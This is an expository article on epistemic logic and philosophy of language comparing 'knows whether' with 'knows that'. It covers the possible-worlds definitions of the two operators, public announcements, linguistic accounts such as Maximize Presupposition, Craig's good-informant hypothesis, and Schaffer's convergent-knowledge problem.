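# Knowing whether and knowing that: which should epistemic logic take as basic?

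## What is the difference between knowing that and knowing whether?

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies reasoning about knowledge and belief. Its formulas describe agents, who may be people, players in a game or programs on a network. An agent can know that a proposition is true only if it is true, but can know whether it is true even if it is false, because knowing whether means knowing the answer to a yes-or-no question. Logicians usually take "knows that" as basic and define "knows whether" from it.

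A conference organiser who has invited a speaker often needs to know only whether the speaker will come. Either answer lets her settle the programme, because she can give the slot to somebody else if the speaker refuses. She cannot settle it until she gets a reply. *Knowing Whether* (Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch, 2013) uses examples of this kind to motivate a logic that has an operator for "knows whether" and none for "knows that".

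### Possible worlds

The standard way of making such phrases exact goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). *Beyond knowing that* (Wang 2016) summarises Hintikka's account of knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. An agent who lacks information considers several ways things might be, which logicians call possible worlds. New information rules some of them out, and the agent knows whatever is true in all that remain. A possible-worlds model consists of a set of worlds, the facts true at each world, and, for each agent, a relation linking every world to the worlds the agent considers possible there.

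The organiser's model needs only two worlds. Let p stand for "the speaker is coming", which is true in world w and false in world v. In a diagram, each world is a dot, and an arrow from one dot to another means that an organiser in the first world would consider the second possible. Before the reply, she cannot tell the two worlds apart, so arrows run between them in both directions. Each dot also has a loop, an arrow to itself, because nothing she learns could rule out the world she is actually in. The reply removes the arrows between the dots and leaves the loops. She then considers only her actual world possible, which is w if the speaker accepted and v if the speaker declined.

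Two clauses now define the operators, for an agent i and any sentence φ:

- K_i φ ("i knows that φ") is true at a world if φ is true at every world that i considers possible from there.
- Kw_i φ ("i knows whether φ") is true at a world if φ has the same truth value at every world that i considers possible from there.

Before the reply, the organiser considers a p-world w and a not-p-world v possible. She knows neither that p nor that not-p, so she does not know whether p, which means she is ignorant about p. After the reply, K p is true at w and false at v, while Kw p is true at both. The single formula Kw p therefore describes her position after any definite answer.

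Kw p is easy to confuse with K(p ∨ ¬p), which is much more trivial. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015), the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Epistemic Logic*, compares K(p ∨ ¬p) with K p ∨ K ¬p, the formula for knowing whether. The organiser satisfies K(p ∨ ¬p) from the start, because at every world the speaker either comes or does not, but she satisfies K p ∨ K ¬p only once she has her answer.

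Knowing whether is logically weaker than knowing that. If φ is true at every world an agent considers possible, then φ has the same truth value at all of them, so K_i φ entails Kw_i φ. The converse fails at v after the refusal, where the organiser knows whether the speaker is coming but does not know that the speaker is coming. In a world where p is true, however, the organiser has to rule out exactly the same alternatives to know whether p as to know that p. The weakness is in the description, since somebody who hears only that she knows whether p learns less than somebody who hears that she knows that p.

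### How each operator defines the other

Two equivalences tie the operators together:

Kw_i φ = K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ

K_i φ = φ ∧ Kw_i φ

The equivalence for Kw holds in every possible-worlds model. Suppose Kw_i φ is true at some world. Then φ has the same truth value at all the worlds i considers possible there. If φ is true at all of them, K_i φ holds. Otherwise, φ is false at all of them, and K_i ¬φ holds. Conversely, if K_i φ or K_i ¬φ holds, then φ has the same truth value at all the worlds i considers possible, so Kw_i φ holds.

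The equivalence for K needs the further assumption that knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know a falsehood. Factivity corresponds to the loops in the drawing, which ensure that the actual world is always among the agent's possibilities. The agent can therefore never rule out the truth. Suppose K_i φ is true at w. Then φ is true at all the worlds i considers possible, so Kw_i φ is true at w. Since w is one of those worlds, φ is also true at w. Conversely, suppose φ and Kw_i φ are both true at w. Then φ has the same truth value at all the worlds i considers possible. Since w is one of them and φ is true at w, φ is true at all of them, so K_i φ is true at w.

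Both halves of that proof used the loop at w. Without it, an organiser might be convinced that the speaker is not coming when the speaker is in fact on the train. All the worlds she considers possible agree about p, and p is true, yet she does not believe that p. The equivalence therefore fails for belief, which need not be factive.

Where the equivalence holds, it also applies to operators nested inside complex formulas. For example, in "Ann knows that Bob knows that p", or K_a K_b p, replacing the inner operator gives K_a(p ∧ Kw_b p), and then replacing the outer one gives (p ∧ Kw_b p) ∧ Kw_a(p ∧ Kw_b p). The result is clumsy but equivalent to the original. Fan and colleagues define translations in both directions between K and Kw for all formulas, and conclude that the two languages can express the same things over models where every world is accessible from itself.

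One further equivalence follows at once from the definition of Kw:

Kw_i φ = Kw_i ¬φ

An agent who knows whether φ also knows whether not-φ, because if φ has the same truth value in every world the agent considers possible, so does not-φ. By contrast, nobody can know both that φ and that not-φ. Saying that someone knows whether φ therefore doesn't reveal whether φ is true. The game theorists Hart, Heifetz and Samet (1996), in *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces*, say that the sentence "Alice knows whether the hatter is mad" concerns only Alice's state of mind and implies nothing about the hatter's sanity. That is right about the hatter but a little too strong about Alice. If she were certain he was mad and mistaken, she would not know whether he was mad. The sentence therefore implies that her opinion is correct, without revealing which opinion she holds.

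This neutrality matters when one agent describes another. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob travelling separately to a job interview in a coffeehouse. Shortly before the interview, each has reached a station within walking distance and so knows whether he or she will be on time, but has no news of the other. Bob knows that Alice knows whether she will be on time. He cannot know that Alice knows that she will be on time, because her knowledge is factive. If he knew this, he could infer that she will be on time, and he does not know whether she will be.

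### S5 and public announcements

Factivity is the only assumption about knowledge so far. Much work in computer science and game theory also assumes that agents who know something know that they know it, and that agents who do not know something know that they do not. The resulting logic is called S5. In an S5 model, each agent's possibilities partition the worlds into separate cells, and the agent can tell two worlds apart exactly when they are in different cells.

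S5 is an idealisation. Hintikka himself rejected the principle that people always know what they do not know, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), and in possible-worlds models generally, agents know every logical consequence of what they know. The dispute over whether people always know what they do not know does not affect the two interdefinitions, because their proofs used only the loops.

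Partitions make the operators easy to picture. In the encyclopedia's running example, Zoe can hear her yard but can't see it. If the hen is there, it clucks, while the dog never barks. The four possible worlds are hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. Zoe's hearing sorts them into two cells, one with clucking and one without. She knows whether a proposition is true when it has the same truth value in every world in her cell. The hen is present throughout one cell and absent throughout the other, so in all four worlds she knows whether the hen is there. Each cell contains one world with the dog and one without it, so in all four she is ignorant about whether the dog is there.

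Knowledge changes as people talk, and the simplest kind of talk to model is the public announcement, a truthful statement that everybody hears. The announcement removes every world where the statement is false and leaves the remaining worlds and the arrows between them unchanged. Logicians write [φ]ψ for "after a truthful public announcement of φ, ψ is true". Suppose that there is a hen and no dog, and a neighbour calls out, "There is exactly one animal in your yard." This removes the world with both animals and the world with neither. Zoe can tell the two remaining worlds, hen only and dog only, apart by ear, so when she hears clucking she concludes that there is no dog.

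If the yard had held only the dog, Zoe would have learned from the same announcement that there was a dog. So at both remaining worlds Zoe knows whether there is a dog, but "Zoe knows that there is no dog" is true at only one of them. One short formula using Kw can therefore record the announcement's effect on Zoe's knowledge in any yard where it is truthfully made.

### A short history

G. H. von Wright began the modern formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Hintikka gave it its possible-worlds form in 1962. The last chapter of Hintikka's book is about "knowing who", but he defined that in terms of "knows that" too.

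The knowing-whether operator, Kw, comes from the logic of necessity. In the 1960s the logicians Montgomery and Routley tried taking non-contingency as basic, where a proposition is non-contingent if it is necessarily true or necessarily false. Replacing "necessarily" with "the agent knows that" turns non-contingency into knowing whether. Fan (2026), in *A logic of strong contingency*, finds the corresponding definition of K from Kw in their logics, where a proposition is necessary if it is true and non-contingent. The operator later gained other readings. For belief, Wang reads it as being opinionated about a question. In arithmetic, as Sierra Miranda, Wang and Zenger (2026) explain in *Proof Theory for Non-Contingency Logic*, it expresses that a statement is decidable, meaning that the axioms prove either it or its negation.

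Jan Plaza brought the operator into the study of communication in a 1989 workshop paper that for years was hard to find in print. Van Ditmarsch (2007), in *Comments to 'logics of public communications'*, remarks that papers on the dynamics of knowledge routinely cite Plaza's paper as the first logic of public announcements, and admits never having seen the original proceedings. Plaza's operators for knowing whether and for knowing a value, such as the PIN of a bank card, are mentioned less often. Plaza used them to analyse a puzzle about two people who learn the sum and the product of two numbers, and left open which axioms govern them once announcements are in the language.

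Hart and colleagues, working in economics, presented the "knows whether" operator as new in 1996, thirty years after Montgomery and Routley's work on it. They used it to give a short proof that two agents can be in uncountably many different states of knowledge about a single fact. Starting in 2003, van der Hoek and Lomuscio developed a logic whose basic operator means "is ignorant whether". *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) compares this notion with others that logicians have proposed, including ignorance as unknown truth, where φ is true and the agent does not know it. If knowledge is factive, φ is an unknown truth exactly when φ is true and the agent is ignorant whether φ.

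Van der Hoek and Lomuscio found axioms for arbitrary models but thought it would be hard to find them for narrower classes. Fan and colleagues supplied axioms for several of those classes, including S5. They also supplied axioms for the language with public announcements, which answered a version of Plaza's question. Sierra Miranda and colleagues have since built a single family of proof systems that covers many kinds of model. They recommend the epistemic reading of the operator for tasks that aim to resolve an uncertainty, whatever the answer turns out to be.

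### Which operator should be basic?

Many pairs of notions in logic define each other. "All" and "some" do so with the help of negation, and few people worry about which comes first. K and Kw are a less comfortable pair, because Kw can define K only where the attitude is factive. Knowledge is factive, so here each operator can define the other, and Hart and colleagues claim philosophical priority for neither: "The question of which operator to use is one of convenience." They then give a proof that is short with one operator and cumbersome with the other, so convenience can evidently matter a good deal in choosing which to take as primitive.

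## Why do English speakers say "knows whether"?

Speakers often need to say that somebody else has an answer they lack. A woman in a windowless office can say "John knows whether it is raining" when John has just come in from the street. She should not say "John knows that it is raining", because that would commit her to the claim that it is raining. Aloni (2013), in *Questions, identity and knowledge*, gives this as the reason people do not always use "knows that".

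This suggests a simple rule, that speakers say "whether" when they lack the answer and "that" when they have it. Much evidence fits the rule. In most settings it is odd to say "Aisha knows whether I am in bed", since people can usually tell whether they are in bed. "I know whether Ben is Canadian" is odd too, unless the speaker is being coy.

Paillé and Schwarz, in *Knowing whether and Ignorance Inferences*, show how a listener could work out that the speaker does not know the answer. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, under which cooperative speakers give as much relevant information as they can. Suppose somebody says "Aisha knows whether Ben is Canadian". "Aisha knows that Ben is Canadian" would have been more informative, so the speaker presumably does not believe it. But the speaker does believe that Aisha has the right answer, so a speaker who also believed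 that Ben is Canadian would have to believe that Aisha knows he is. The speaker therefore does not believe that Ben is Canadian. The same reasoning, with "not Canadian" in place of "Canadian", shows that the speaker does not believe the opposite either.

### When the speaker has the answer

Speaker ignorance doesn't fully explain when people say "knows whether". *Know whether and -ever free relative clauses* (Abenina-Adar, 2019) discusses several short conversations in which the speaker has an answer, or claims to have one. In one, from Paillé and Schwarz, a game-show host tells a contestant, "Aisha knows whether Ben is Canadian, and so do I", and asks the contestant to find out whether he is. "Whether" is acceptable here even though the host knows the answer. Nobody expects a game-show host to share everything, so the contestant has no reason to take the host's silence about the answer as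 a sign of ignorance.

In another conversation, one colleague says there won't be a talk on Monday, and another insists there will. "You're wrong, just ask Elsie," the first replies. "She knows whether there will be a talk." Both speakers have firm opinions, and "whether" is again fine.

"Knows whether" stops being fine when the colleagues agree that there will be a talk. Suppose one says they can't meet on Monday because there will be a talk, and the other offers to tell Elsie. "No need," says the first. "Elsie knows that there will be a talk." If the speaker says "whether" instead, the reply sounds wrong. The example comes from Eckardt's *The syntax and pragmatics of embedded yes/no questions* (2007). Eckardt's informants strongly disliked the version with "whether", and some called it ungrammatical. On reflection, the informants said they would prefer "that".

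In the last conversation, unlike the other two, both parties openly accept the answer. Linguists call what the parties to a conversation publicly take for granted their common ground. Abenina-Adar's rule is that "knows whether" is odd when the answer is in the common ground, and acceptable otherwise. The contestant doesn't know whether Ben is Canadian, and the quarrelling colleagues haven't settled whether there will be a talk, so the answer isn't in the common ground in either case.

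Abenina-Adar models the common ground as the set of situations compatible with what the parties publicly believe. The answer is common ground when there is a talk in all of these situations or in none of them. The definition of Kw has the same form, but it uses an agent's possible worlds instead of these situations.

The rule about common ground doesn't fully explain what listeners infer. If a stranger remarks that Aisha knows whether Ben is Canadian, most listeners will conclude that the stranger doesn't know, not just that the question is unsettled between them. Abenina-Adar acknowledges this inference but doesn't try to derive it. Paillé and Schwarz derive it with Gricean reasoning that is compatible with the rule.

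### Two explanations of the rule

The Gricean reasoning cannot explain why "whether" is odd in the conversation where the colleagues agree. "Elsie knows whether there will be a talk" means that if there will be a talk, Elsie knows that there will be, and if there won't, she knows that there won't. Both colleagues already accept that there will be a talk, so they can infer from the first conditional that Elsie knows there will be one. "Whether" and "that" therefore give the listener the same new information, and a maxim about giving enough information provides no reason to choose one over the other.

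Eckardt's explanation is that "whether" is needlessly complex. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, and a listener has to pick out the true one to work out what Elsie knows. A clause with "that" states the true answer directly. When two phrases would convey the same thing, speakers need a reason to choose the more roundabout one. Eckardt compares this to "cause to die", which suggests something unusual about the death because the speaker could have said "kill".

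Abenina-Adar appeals instead to presuppositions, which are what a speaker takes for granted in using a sentence. "The sun is shining" presupposes that there is exactly one sun. "A sun is shining" lacks this presupposition and sounds absurd, even though it is true and gives a listener on Earth just as much information about the weather. The linguist Irene Heim proposed in 1991 that speakers follow a principle now called Maximize Presupposition. If two relevant sentences would add the same information to the conversation, the speaker must use the one with the stronger presupposition, as long as the common ground already supports that presupposition.

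"Elsie knows that there will be a talk" presupposes that there will be a talk, while "Elsie knows whether there will be a talk" presupposes only that there either will or won't be one, which is trivial. When the colleagues agree that there will be a talk, the common ground supports the stronger presupposition and the two sentences are equally informative, so the principle requires the speaker to say "that". When they disagree, or when one of them doesn't know, the common ground doesn't support that presupposition, and the speaker may say "whether".

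The same pattern appears with other verbs. "Elsie already heard whether there will be a talk" and "Elsie already discovered whether there will be a talk" are odd when everybody already accepts that there will be one, because these verbs also presuppose the truth of a following "that"-clause. "Elsie is wondering whether there will be a talk" is fine there, because we can't say "Elsie is wondering that there will be a talk", so "whether" has no competitor. "Agree" takes both kinds of clause but doesn't presuppose either answer. Two people watching an experiment may both know that a ball is in Box 1 and still say that the subjects agree on whether it is in Box 1.

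Neither explanation is complete. Eckardt noticed that "Elsie already knows who will come to the party" is natural even when the speakers have just gone through the guest list. Eckardt suggests that the competition doesn't affect "who" because its answer may be a long list, whereas a yes-or-no question always has an answer as short as the question. Abenina-Adar does not resolve the case.

Negative sentences are harder to explain. "Elsie doesn't know whether there will be a talk" is acceptable when everyone else knows that there will be one. But "Elsie doesn't know that there will be a talk" presupposes the talk, so Maximize Presupposition should require that sentence instead. One possible solution, which Abenina-Adar takes from Paillé and Schwarz's work, is that the two sentences suggest different things about Elsie. Paillé and Schwarz observe that listeners take "Aisha doesn't know whether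 Ben is Canadian" to mean that Aisha has no opinion. It sounds wrong to say that Aisha doesn't know whether Ben is Canadian because he lied to her about it, since the lie would have given her a false opinion.

In epistemic logic, ¬Kw p is true of people who are mistaken about p as well as people who have no opinion, while the English "doesn't know whether" usually suggests that someone has no opinion. For example, let p be "Ben is Canadian". If Ben is Canadian but has convinced Aisha that he isn't, she knows neither that he is nor that he isn't, so ¬Kw p is true of her.

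Abenina-Adar prefers Maximize Presupposition to needless complexity as an explanation because linguists have a better worked-out theory of it, but offers no evidence that favours it. The judgments are also delicate, and some English speakers hear no contrast between "whether" and "that" in the Elsie conversation.

### When everyone knows all the answers

In Abenina-Adar's most interesting examples, the answers are common ground and "whether" is still the right word. John, Bill and Al are the only boys in a group. John and Bill get a lift home after school, and Al doesn't. Somebody asks if the boys need a reminder, and the reply is "No need. Every boy knows whether he will be picked up." The speaker and the listener both know the arrangements for all three boys, but "Every boy knows that he will be picked up" would be wrong, because Al won't be.

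If all three boys will be picked up instead, "Every boy knows that he will be picked up" becomes natural and "knows whether" becomes odd.

Maximize Presupposition predicts both judgments. A sentence about every boy generally inherits a presupposition about each of them, so "Every boy knows that he will be picked up" presupposes that all the boys will be, and "Every boy knows that he won't be picked up" presupposes that none will be. If two boys are getting a lift and one isn't, the common ground contradicts both presuppositions, so the speaker can use neither sentence. If all three are getting a lift, the common ground supports the first presupposition, and the speaker has to use the first sentence. Eckardt's explanation seems to give the same results, since no equally simple sentence with "that" means the same as the "whether" sentence in the mixed case.

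Occasions can vary in the same way as people. Suppose there was a talk on the first two Mondays of the month but not on the other two, and Elsie had read the schedule each time. We can say "Elsie always knew whether there would be a talk" even though everybody remembers which Mondays had one. If there had been a talk every Monday, "that" would be better.

The embedded question itself has to vary. "Everyone knows whether there will be a talk" mentions many people, but the embedded question is about one talk and has one answer. Once the speakers agree that there will be a talk, "whether" is as odd there as it was with Elsie alone.

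These examples give "knows whether" a use that has nothing to do with anybody's ignorance. Write p_j, p_b and p_a for the propositions that John, Bill and Al will get a lift. A speaker who wanted to use only "that" would have to go through the boys one at a time:

K_j p_j ∧ K_b p_b ∧ K_a ¬p_a

With "whether", the same description fits every boy:

Kw_j p_j ∧ Kw_b p_b ∧ Kw_a p_a

The second formula also remains true if the school changes the arrangements and tells each boy about his own, while the first has to be rewritten. For three boys the saving is small, but an English speaker can cover a whole school in one sentence.

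### Picking out an informant

The explanations so far concern which of two existing phrases a speaker should choose. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, the philosopher Edward Craig (1990) asks the prior question of why people have a concept of knowledge at all. He starts with a hypothesis about the social needs that the concept meets and tries to reconstruct the concept from it. Craig calls this method conceptual synthesis, and MacBain (2004) contrasts it with the usual search for necessary and sufficient conditions that match our intuitions.

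The need Craig has in mind is for good informants. Nobody can find out everything alone, and people say many false things. Somebody who wants to know whether the bridge is open cannot check each answer against the facts, since anyone who could do that would not need to ask. But they can choose whom to ask, and on Craig's hypothesis, the concept of knowledge serves to mark people who are likely to give the right answer.

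An inquirer has to pick an informant before having the answer, so needs a description that fits a good informant whatever the answer turns out to be. "She knows whether the bridge is open" fits this need, but an inquirer in a position to say "She knows that the bridge is open" would no longer need to ask. Craig thinks the approach explains why many languages have both "knows whether" and "knows that".

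Craig also distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. A man who walks in with a dripping umbrella is a source of information about the weather even if he has not noticed the rain. He is an informant only if he can tell people about it. Craig ties knowledge to informants and uses the distinction to explain why knowledge requires belief.

MacBain regards the good informant as the central part of Craig's method and perhaps the most problematic. Animals pose one difficulty. Hanson (2010), in *The Epistemological Significance of Reflective Access*, compares Craig's approach with that of Hilary Kornblith, who stresses the continuity between human and animal knowledge. A fox may know whether there is a dog in the yard, but it can't tell an inquirer. If this is the same kind of knowledge as ours, being a good informant cannot be what makes somebody a knower. A defender of Craig can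 reply that the hypothesis explains why people developed the concept, and that they may since have extended it to creatures that tell them nothing. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any use of "know" could count as a later extension.

The examples in this section support Craig only in part. "Ask Elsie, she knows whether there will be a talk" fits his hypothesis. "No need to tell Elsie, she knows that there will be a talk" serves a different purpose, to find out who still lacks the information. In the example of the boys waiting for their lifts, the speaker says "whether" even though the boys are not informants either, since the speaker already knows everything they could report.

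Eckardt, following the linguist Dwight Bolinger, argues that English speakers can use "if" when they care mainly about one answer and "whether" when they care equally about both. "The captain needs to know if you tend to get seasick" suggests that the crew wants to help the passengers who do. With "whether", the captain seems equally interested in those who don't, perhaps to compile statistics. In Bolinger's own example, "Please tell me if you want to marry me" is more likely to succeed than "Please tell me whether you want to marry me", which sounds as if the speaker has equally good plans in case of a refusal. Eckardt admits that such contrasts are hard to construct and that speakers vary. Where the contrasts hold, "whether" matches Kw better than "if" does, because Kw p and Kw ¬p are equivalent.

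### How common is "knows whether"?

"Knows that" is much more common than "knows whether", at least on the web. Wang reported about 574 million Google hits for "know that" and 28 million for "know whether", a ratio of roughly 20 to 1. For "knows that" and "knows whether", the figures were 50.7 million and 0.51 million, or about 100 to 1. "Know what" (592 million) and "know how" (490 million) were about as common as "know that".

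These numbers are rough. Eckardt, who also used web searches, calls the internet both the richest and the least reliable source of this kind. A search for "know that" finds "I know that man", which isn't about knowing a proposition, and misses "I know it's raining", which omits "that". A search for "know whether" misses "know if".

"Doesn't know whether", "want to know whether" and "do you know whether" all contain "know" rather than "knows", so they raise only the count for "know whether". If such phrases account for much of the gap between the two ratios, people use "whether" especially often when somebody lacks an answer or is looking for one. This is only a guess, because Wang's figures don't separate these uses. Speakers can also need a phrase that they rarely use, as the woman in the windowless office would need "whether" if she had only "that".

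### Why not "believes whether"?

English speakers say "Bill knows that Mary left" and "Bill knows whether Mary left". They also say "Bill believes that Mary left", but "Bill believes whether Mary left" sounds ungrammatical. This is puzzling because the sentence could sensibly mean that Bill has an opinion on whether Mary left, which is how logicians read Kw when they apply it to belief.

Theiler, Roelofsen and Aloni (2019), in *Picky predicates*, offer an explanation based on another peculiarity of "believe". If somebody says "Mary doesn't believe that Ann left", listeners usually understand that Mary believes Ann did not leave, although strictly she might have no opinion. Linguists call this effect neg-raising, because the "not" seems to belong to the lower clause. "Think" and "seem" behave the same way, but "know" does not. In 1982 Richard Zuber claimed that no neg-raising verb accepts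 an embedded question.

To derive Zuber's claim, Theiler and colleagues start by assuming, as others had before them, that "believe" presupposes that the believer has an opinion. "Mary believes that Ann left" then presupposes that Mary either believes that Ann left or believes that she didn't. This accounts for neg-raising, because if the presupposition holds and Mary does not believe that Ann left, it follows that she believes that Ann didn't.

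With "whether" in place of "that", "Mary believes whether Ann left" would assert that Mary's beliefs settle the question. The presupposition would require them either to settle the question or to rule out both answers. Consistent beliefs cannot rule out both, because Ann either left or didn't, so the presupposition is equivalent to the assertion. The sentence would therefore be true whenever its presupposition held, and nobody could use it to convey new information.

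Uninformative sentences are normally still grammatical, as "Every tree is a tree" shows. Theiler and colleagues therefore borrow a distinction between two kinds of triviality from the linguist Jon Gajewski. "Every tree is a tree" is trivial only because "tree" occurs twice, and replacing the second "tree" with "plant" removes the triviality. But "Mary believes whether Ann left" stays trivial whatever one puts in place of "Mary" and "Ann left". On Gajewski's theory, speakers perceive this second kind of triviality as bad grammar.

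The generalisation behind this explanation, that neg-raising verbs reject questions, may be false. White (2021), in *On believing and hoping whether*, tested it on the 517 English verbs that people had rated as acceptable with a "that"-clause. Participants in earlier experiments had judged how far each verb shows neg-raising and how natural it sounds with questions. If the generalisation is true, verbs that score high on the first measure should tend to score low on the second. White's simulations indicated that even very noisy data should then hardly ever give a correlation above 0.09, but the actual correlation was 0.22. This counts against the generalisation across the whole vocabulary, but less directly against the explanation of "believes whether", because a verb could score high for questions by accepting either "whether" or "which".

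White also found "believe whether" in large collections of American English and web text. One writer, describing a childhood without religion, "struggled to believe whether I could trust the Scriptures". White finds such sentences perfectly acceptable, though a reviewer of the paper liked some of them less. A defender of Theiler and colleagues could reply that this writer has no settled opinion, so the usual presupposition is absent. That reply doesn't work for White's best example, which concerns a former prosecutor who had said publicly that officials in Washington were protecting a company. The writer takes it for granted that the prosecutor held this opinion, and remarks that believing whether the officials had such a policy is not the same as proving it.

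A better-known exception does not extend to "whether". Roberts (2019) points out that "believe" accepts questions after "can't" or "won't", as in "You won't believe who won". Theiler and colleagues note that "You won't believe whether Mary won" is still bad, and that "believe" becomes factive in the good cases. Somebody who says "You won't believe who won" is talking about the person who actually won.

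## Is knowing whether only knowing one of two propositions?

The definition of Kw makes knowing whether p the same as knowing that p or knowing that not-p. Many philosophers treat all questions this way. They hold what Schaffer (2007) calls the reductive view in *Knowing the Answer*, that to know the answer to a question is simply to know the proposition that truly answers it. When it is six o'clock, knowing what time it is means knowing that it is six o'clock.

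Hintikka analysed "knows who" in this way. In 1982 David Lewis did the same for "knows whether": Holmes knows whether Green or Scarlet did it if he knows whichever of the two alternatives is true. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson extended the idea to "knows how". On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. The extension to "how" remains very controversial, but Habgood-Coote says in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour* that the view has fairly wide support for other questions.

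The reductive view is attractive partly because "knows" seems to mean the same thing before "that" and before "whether". In "Aisha knows that Ben has moved, and whether he likes his new flat", a single "knows" serves both clauses. Schaffer uses such sentences to show that the word has one meaning, but he thinks the reductive view is false.

### Bush, Jackson and Ferrell

Suppose George W. Bush is speaking on television. A viewer can tell him from the singer Janet Jackson, but not from the comedian Will Ferrell, who does a good impression of him. She seems to know whether Bush or Jackson is on television, but not whether Bush or Ferrell is. Schaffer's argument rests on a conflict between three premises:

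1. To know the answer to a question is to know the proposition that truly answers it.
2. "Bush is on television" is the true answer both to "Is Bush or Jackson on television?" and to "Is Bush or Ferrell on television?"
3. The viewer knows whether Bush or Jackson is on television, but does not know whether Bush or Ferrell is.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the viewer knows the answer to both questions or to neither, depending on whether she knows that Bush is on television, so premise 3 must be false. Schaffer accepts premises 2 and 3 and so rejects premise 1, the reductive view. He calls questions with the same true answer convergent, and the difficulty is now known as the problem of convergent knowledge.

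If there is a goldfinch in the garden, almost anybody can know whether it is a goldfinch or a raven, but perhaps only a birdwatcher can know whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. To know whether the goldfinch is in the garden or at the neighbour's, one has to know where the garden ends. The true answer to all three questions is that there is a goldfinch in the garden, yet each question requires a different informant. Schaffer appeals to Craig's idea that we use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. If so, who counts as knowing should depend on the question.

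### Adding the question to knowledge

Schaffer's solution is to treat knowledge as a relation between a person, a proposition and a question. The viewer knows that Bush is on television as the answer to "Is it Bush or Jackson?", but not as the answer to "Is it Bush or Ferrell?"

Since "knows" has one meaning, Schaffer concludes that knowing that must involve a question too, usually an unspoken one that the conversation supplies. Schaffer and Joshua Knobe tested this idea in a 2012 survey, which Steglich-Petersen (2015) describes in *Knowing the Answer to a Loaded Question*. Participants read about a detective, Mary, who knows that there has been a theft at a jewellery store. She has found Peter's fingerprints on the safe and watched a video of him forcing it open, but has no evidence of what he took. Participants rated the sentence "Mary now knows that Peter stole the rubies" from 1 (disagree)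 to 7 (agree). The average rating was 5.24 when everyone in the story was asking who stole the rubies, and 2.97 when everyone was asking what Peter stole.

The three-place view restricts what people can infer from their knowledge. Nobody can be both Bush and Ferrell, so a viewer who knows that Bush is on television should be able to infer that Ferrell isn't. Schaffer has to block this inference, because otherwise a viewer who knew the answer to the easy question could work out the answer to the hard one.

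Tweedt (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Nearly Convergent Knowledge*, objects that the view also fails to account for some disagreements. Suppose an amateur says that a bird is a goldfinch, and an ornithologist replies that it might be an exotic canary. The ornithologist seems to be challenging the amateur's claim to knowledge. But if the amateur knows only that the bird is a goldfinch rather than a raven, the two are talking about different things. This is a serious problem for the view, but interest in the approach continues. Glanzberg (2018), in *Sources of Context-Dependence*, defends another account on which claims about knowledge depend on a question.

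### Does the viewer really know?

Several replies reject premise 3. One possible reply is that the two "whether" sentences about the viewer sound different but have the same truth value, and that mentioning Ferrell merely suggests that she needs evidence that he isn't on screen. Schaffer answers that speakers can normally cancel such suggestions, but it sounds absurd for the viewer to say that she knows which of the two men it is but has no evidence that it isn't Ferrell. People also say that the viewer does not know, rather than merely avoiding the sentence about Ferrell.

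In *What Mary Did Yesterday*, Brogaard (2009) argues that we judge the two sentences by different standards. We demand much stronger evidence when we think about Ferrell than when we think about Jackson. By the stricter standard, the viewer doesn't know that Bush is on television, so she doesn't know whether it is Bush or Jackson either. By the looser standard, she knows both answers.

Brogaard's supporting argument has a gap. It infers "I know whether Bush or Ferrell is on television" from "I know that Bush or Ferrell is on television", but someone can know that it is one of the two without knowing which. Lewis had warned about this ambiguity, and Brogaard answers the warning with a principle that is plausible only for yes-or-no questions. The point about standards can be made without this step, because a viewer who knows that Bush is on television can infer directly that it is Bush and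 not Ferrell.

Steglich-Petersen traces the contrast to presuppositions. "Sally knows that Peter has stopped smoking" presupposes that Sally knows Peter used to smoke. Similarly, "She knows whether Bush or Jackson is on television" presupposes that she knows it is one of the two. Listeners tend to grant this, and then a glimpse of a man is enough for her to know which. When the sentence is about Bush and Ferrell, they grant that she knows it is one of those two, but the glimpse doesn't help her tell which. Listeners are therefore comparing viewers with different background knowledge.

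To test this, Steglich-Petersen makes the background knowledge explicit. Suppose a reliable producer tells the viewer that either Bush or Jackson is about to appear, and she then glimpses a swaggering, grey-haired man. She can conclude that he is Bush and that he isn't Ferrell, so she knows the answer to both questions. Now suppose the producer had said "Bush or Ferrell", and she had the same glimpse. She wouldn't know that the man was Bush. She would know that he wasn't Jackson, but not whether Bush or Jackson was on television, because it might be Ferrell. In each case, she knows both answers or neither.

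These cases are strong evidence against premise 3, since they hold the viewer's information fixed while comparing the questions. Steglich-Petersen's explanation of the survey is less convincing. "Who stole the rubies?" presupposes that somebody stole rubies, so participants may have assumed that Mary knew this. But participants were told that she had no further information. Steglich-Petersen replies that readers always fill in background, such as Mary's knowledge of how fingerprints work, and may have done so here despite the instruction.

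### What does "knows whether A or B" mean?

The replies so far don't settle what the disputed sentences mean. "Bob knows whether Mary is French or Italian" has two readings. On the first, Bob can answer yes or no to "Is Mary either French or Italian?" If p is "Mary is French" and q is "Mary is Italian", this reading is Kw(p ∨ q). On the second, which is more natural, Bob can say which she is. Linguists call the question he can answer on this reading an alternative question.

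Aloni, Égré and de Jager (2013), in *Knowing whether A or B*, compare four formulas for the second reading:

- K p ∨ K q
- K(p ∧ ¬q) ∨ K(q ∧ ¬p)
- (p → K p) ∧ (q → K q), a simplified version of an analysis by the linguist Lauri Karttunen
- Kw p ∧ Kw q

They defend Kw p ∧ Kw q, which follows a theory of questions by Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. This formula requires Bob to know which of four answers is true: "French", "Italian", "both" or "neither". These answers sort the possible worlds into four groups. The worlds Bob considers possible all belong to the same group exactly when p has the same truth value in all of them and so does q.

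The formulas differ when Mary has neither nationality or both:

| Situation | K p ∨ K q | K(p ∧ ¬q) ∨ K(q ∧ ¬p) | (p → K p) ∧ (q → K q) | Kw p ∧ Kw q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, and Bob knows this | false | false | true | true |
| Neither, but Bob thinks she is French | false | false | true | false |
| Both, but Bob knows only that she is French | true | false | false | false |
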